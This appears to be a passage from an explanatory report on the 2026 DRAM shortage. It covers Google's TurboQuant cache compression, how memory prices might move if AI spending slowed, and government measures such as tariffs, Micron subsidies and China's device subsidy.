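Early in 2026, HP, Dell, Acer and Asus were reportedly considering CXMT's DRAM for some of their PCs. From December 2027, an American law passed in 2022 bars federal agencies from buying products that contain CXMT or YMTC chips. This is a particular problem for HP and Dell, which could use the chips in laptops for other customers but would have to keep the two supply chains apart. Apple considered buying flash from YMTC in 2022 but dropped the plan under political pressure.

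### TurboQuant and more efficient software

On 24 March 2026 Google presented TurboQuant, a method that lets AI models run with less memory. It compresses the key-value cache, the results a language model stores for every token in a conversation. TurboQuant randomly rotates each list of numbers in the cache, which spreads the information evenly across the list, then stores each number in a few bits instead of 16. In Google's tests the cache took up about a sixth of its usual memory, and one step of the calculation ran up to eight times as fast on Nvidia's H100 processor.

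TurboQuant shrinks only the cache, not the model, so the total saving depends on how large the cache is. The 14-billion-parameter model used as an example for laptops takes 7 gigabytes, and a 16,000-token document adds 2.6 gigabytes of cache. TurboQuant would cut the total by 23%, from 9.6 to 7.4 gigabytes. A server that runs the same model for 100 people, each with a document of that length, would need 50 gigabytes instead of 267, a saving of 81%.

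Investors took this as bad news for memory makers, and shares in Micron and SanDisk fell. Shares in Western Digital and Seagate also fell, even though those companies mainly sell hard drives, which do not hold the cache. Retail prices of memory modules fell too over the following months, but stayed far above their old level.

But DRAM makers' average price kept rising in the quarter after the announcement. Module prices may have dipped because sellers and hoarders expected a fall, or because shoppers refused to pay more.

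An AI company that needs less memory for each conversation can buy fewer processors, or it can use the ones it has to serve more people or offer longer conversations. The second choice is usually more profitable while demand for AI is growing quickly. TurboQuant also doesn't reduce the memory used by the ordinary programs that AI agents run on CPUs, and Counterpoint considers these programs an important reason for the growth in server DRAM. More efficient software can slow the growth in demand for memory, but there is no sign that it freed many chips for phones or PCs in 2026.

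### What would happen if AI spending slowed

IDC does not think weaker AI demand would quickly resolve the memory shortage (199IT, *IDC：2026年全球PC出货量2.55亿台，同比下降13.9%*, 2026). It also does not expect PC sales to rebound even if AI cools (Hunt, *Think PC prices are bad now?*, 2026).

There is reason to doubt the second claim because servers use so much memory. They account for 56% of memory revenue, and everything else accounts for 44%. If server owners bought a fifth less and chipmakers sold that memory elsewhere, other buyers would have about 25% more. Revenue is an imperfect measure of quantity, but the extra memory would be more than CXMT could provide in a year.

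Memory orders could also fall faster than AI spending as a whole. TechSpot reports that some data-centre operators have secured chips before they have the power or buildings to use them. These operators can keep opening data centres for a while without ordering more memory.

Several things would delay the benefit to device makers. Cloud companies with take-or-pay contracts could not simply cancel their orders, although a supplier might agree to renegotiate with a customer in trouble. Chipmakers would need months to switch production from HBM to phone memory. They could also cut output and postpone factories, as they did after the slump of 2022–23, which would make another shortage more likely.

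Memory prices could drop well before new factories open. Buyers who expect prices to fall postpone orders and use up their stock, which makes the fall steeper, just as hoarding made the rise steeper. In 2022 and 2023, prices collapsed within about a year. If AI suffered a serious downturn in 2027, memory prices would therefore probably fall before IDC's date of late 2028, even if chipmakers tried to limit the drop.

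IDC's claim is more convincing for PC sales. Many companies replaced their computers before Windows 10 support ended or bought early in 2026 to avoid price rises, so they will not need new ones for several years. A collapse in AI investment would probably also hurt share prices and jobs, and people worried about their income put off buying a laptop even when it gets cheaper. Phone sales might recover sooner in poorer countries, where makers stopped offering phones that many people still wanted.

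### What governments have done

Government action on memory has mostly concerned factories and national security rather than the price of phones and laptops. In December 2024, before the shortage, the United States awarded Micron up to $6.2 billion towards its factories in Idaho and New York. The award may increase supply from 2027, but it does not require Micron to sell any of the output to device makers. The export controls on China limit supply by slowing two companies that make the kinds of memory consumer devices need.

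American tariffs also add to device costs. After the Supreme Court struck down the government's earlier tariffs in February 2026, the administration imposed a 10% tariff on imports under another law and was working to raise it to 15%. IDC warned that makers would pass on some of this cost to customers already paying more for memory. In June, trade groups wrote to the government asking for help with the shortage, which its trade policy had made more expensive.

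Since January 2025 China has subsidised buyers directly, paying 15% of the price of phones, tablets and smartwatches that cost up to 6,000 yuan, with a maximum of 500 yuan (about $70) per device. It has renewed the programme for 2026. The government designed the subsidy to support consumer spending before memory prices rose sharply, but it now offsets part of the increase. On a 1,500-yuan phone it is worth 225 yuan (about $32), roughly what Counterpoint expected makers to add to the price of a low-end phone in March. The subsidy doesn't increase the supply of memory, so if phone makers are short of chips, it mainly helps Chinese buyers outbid people in other countries for the available phones.
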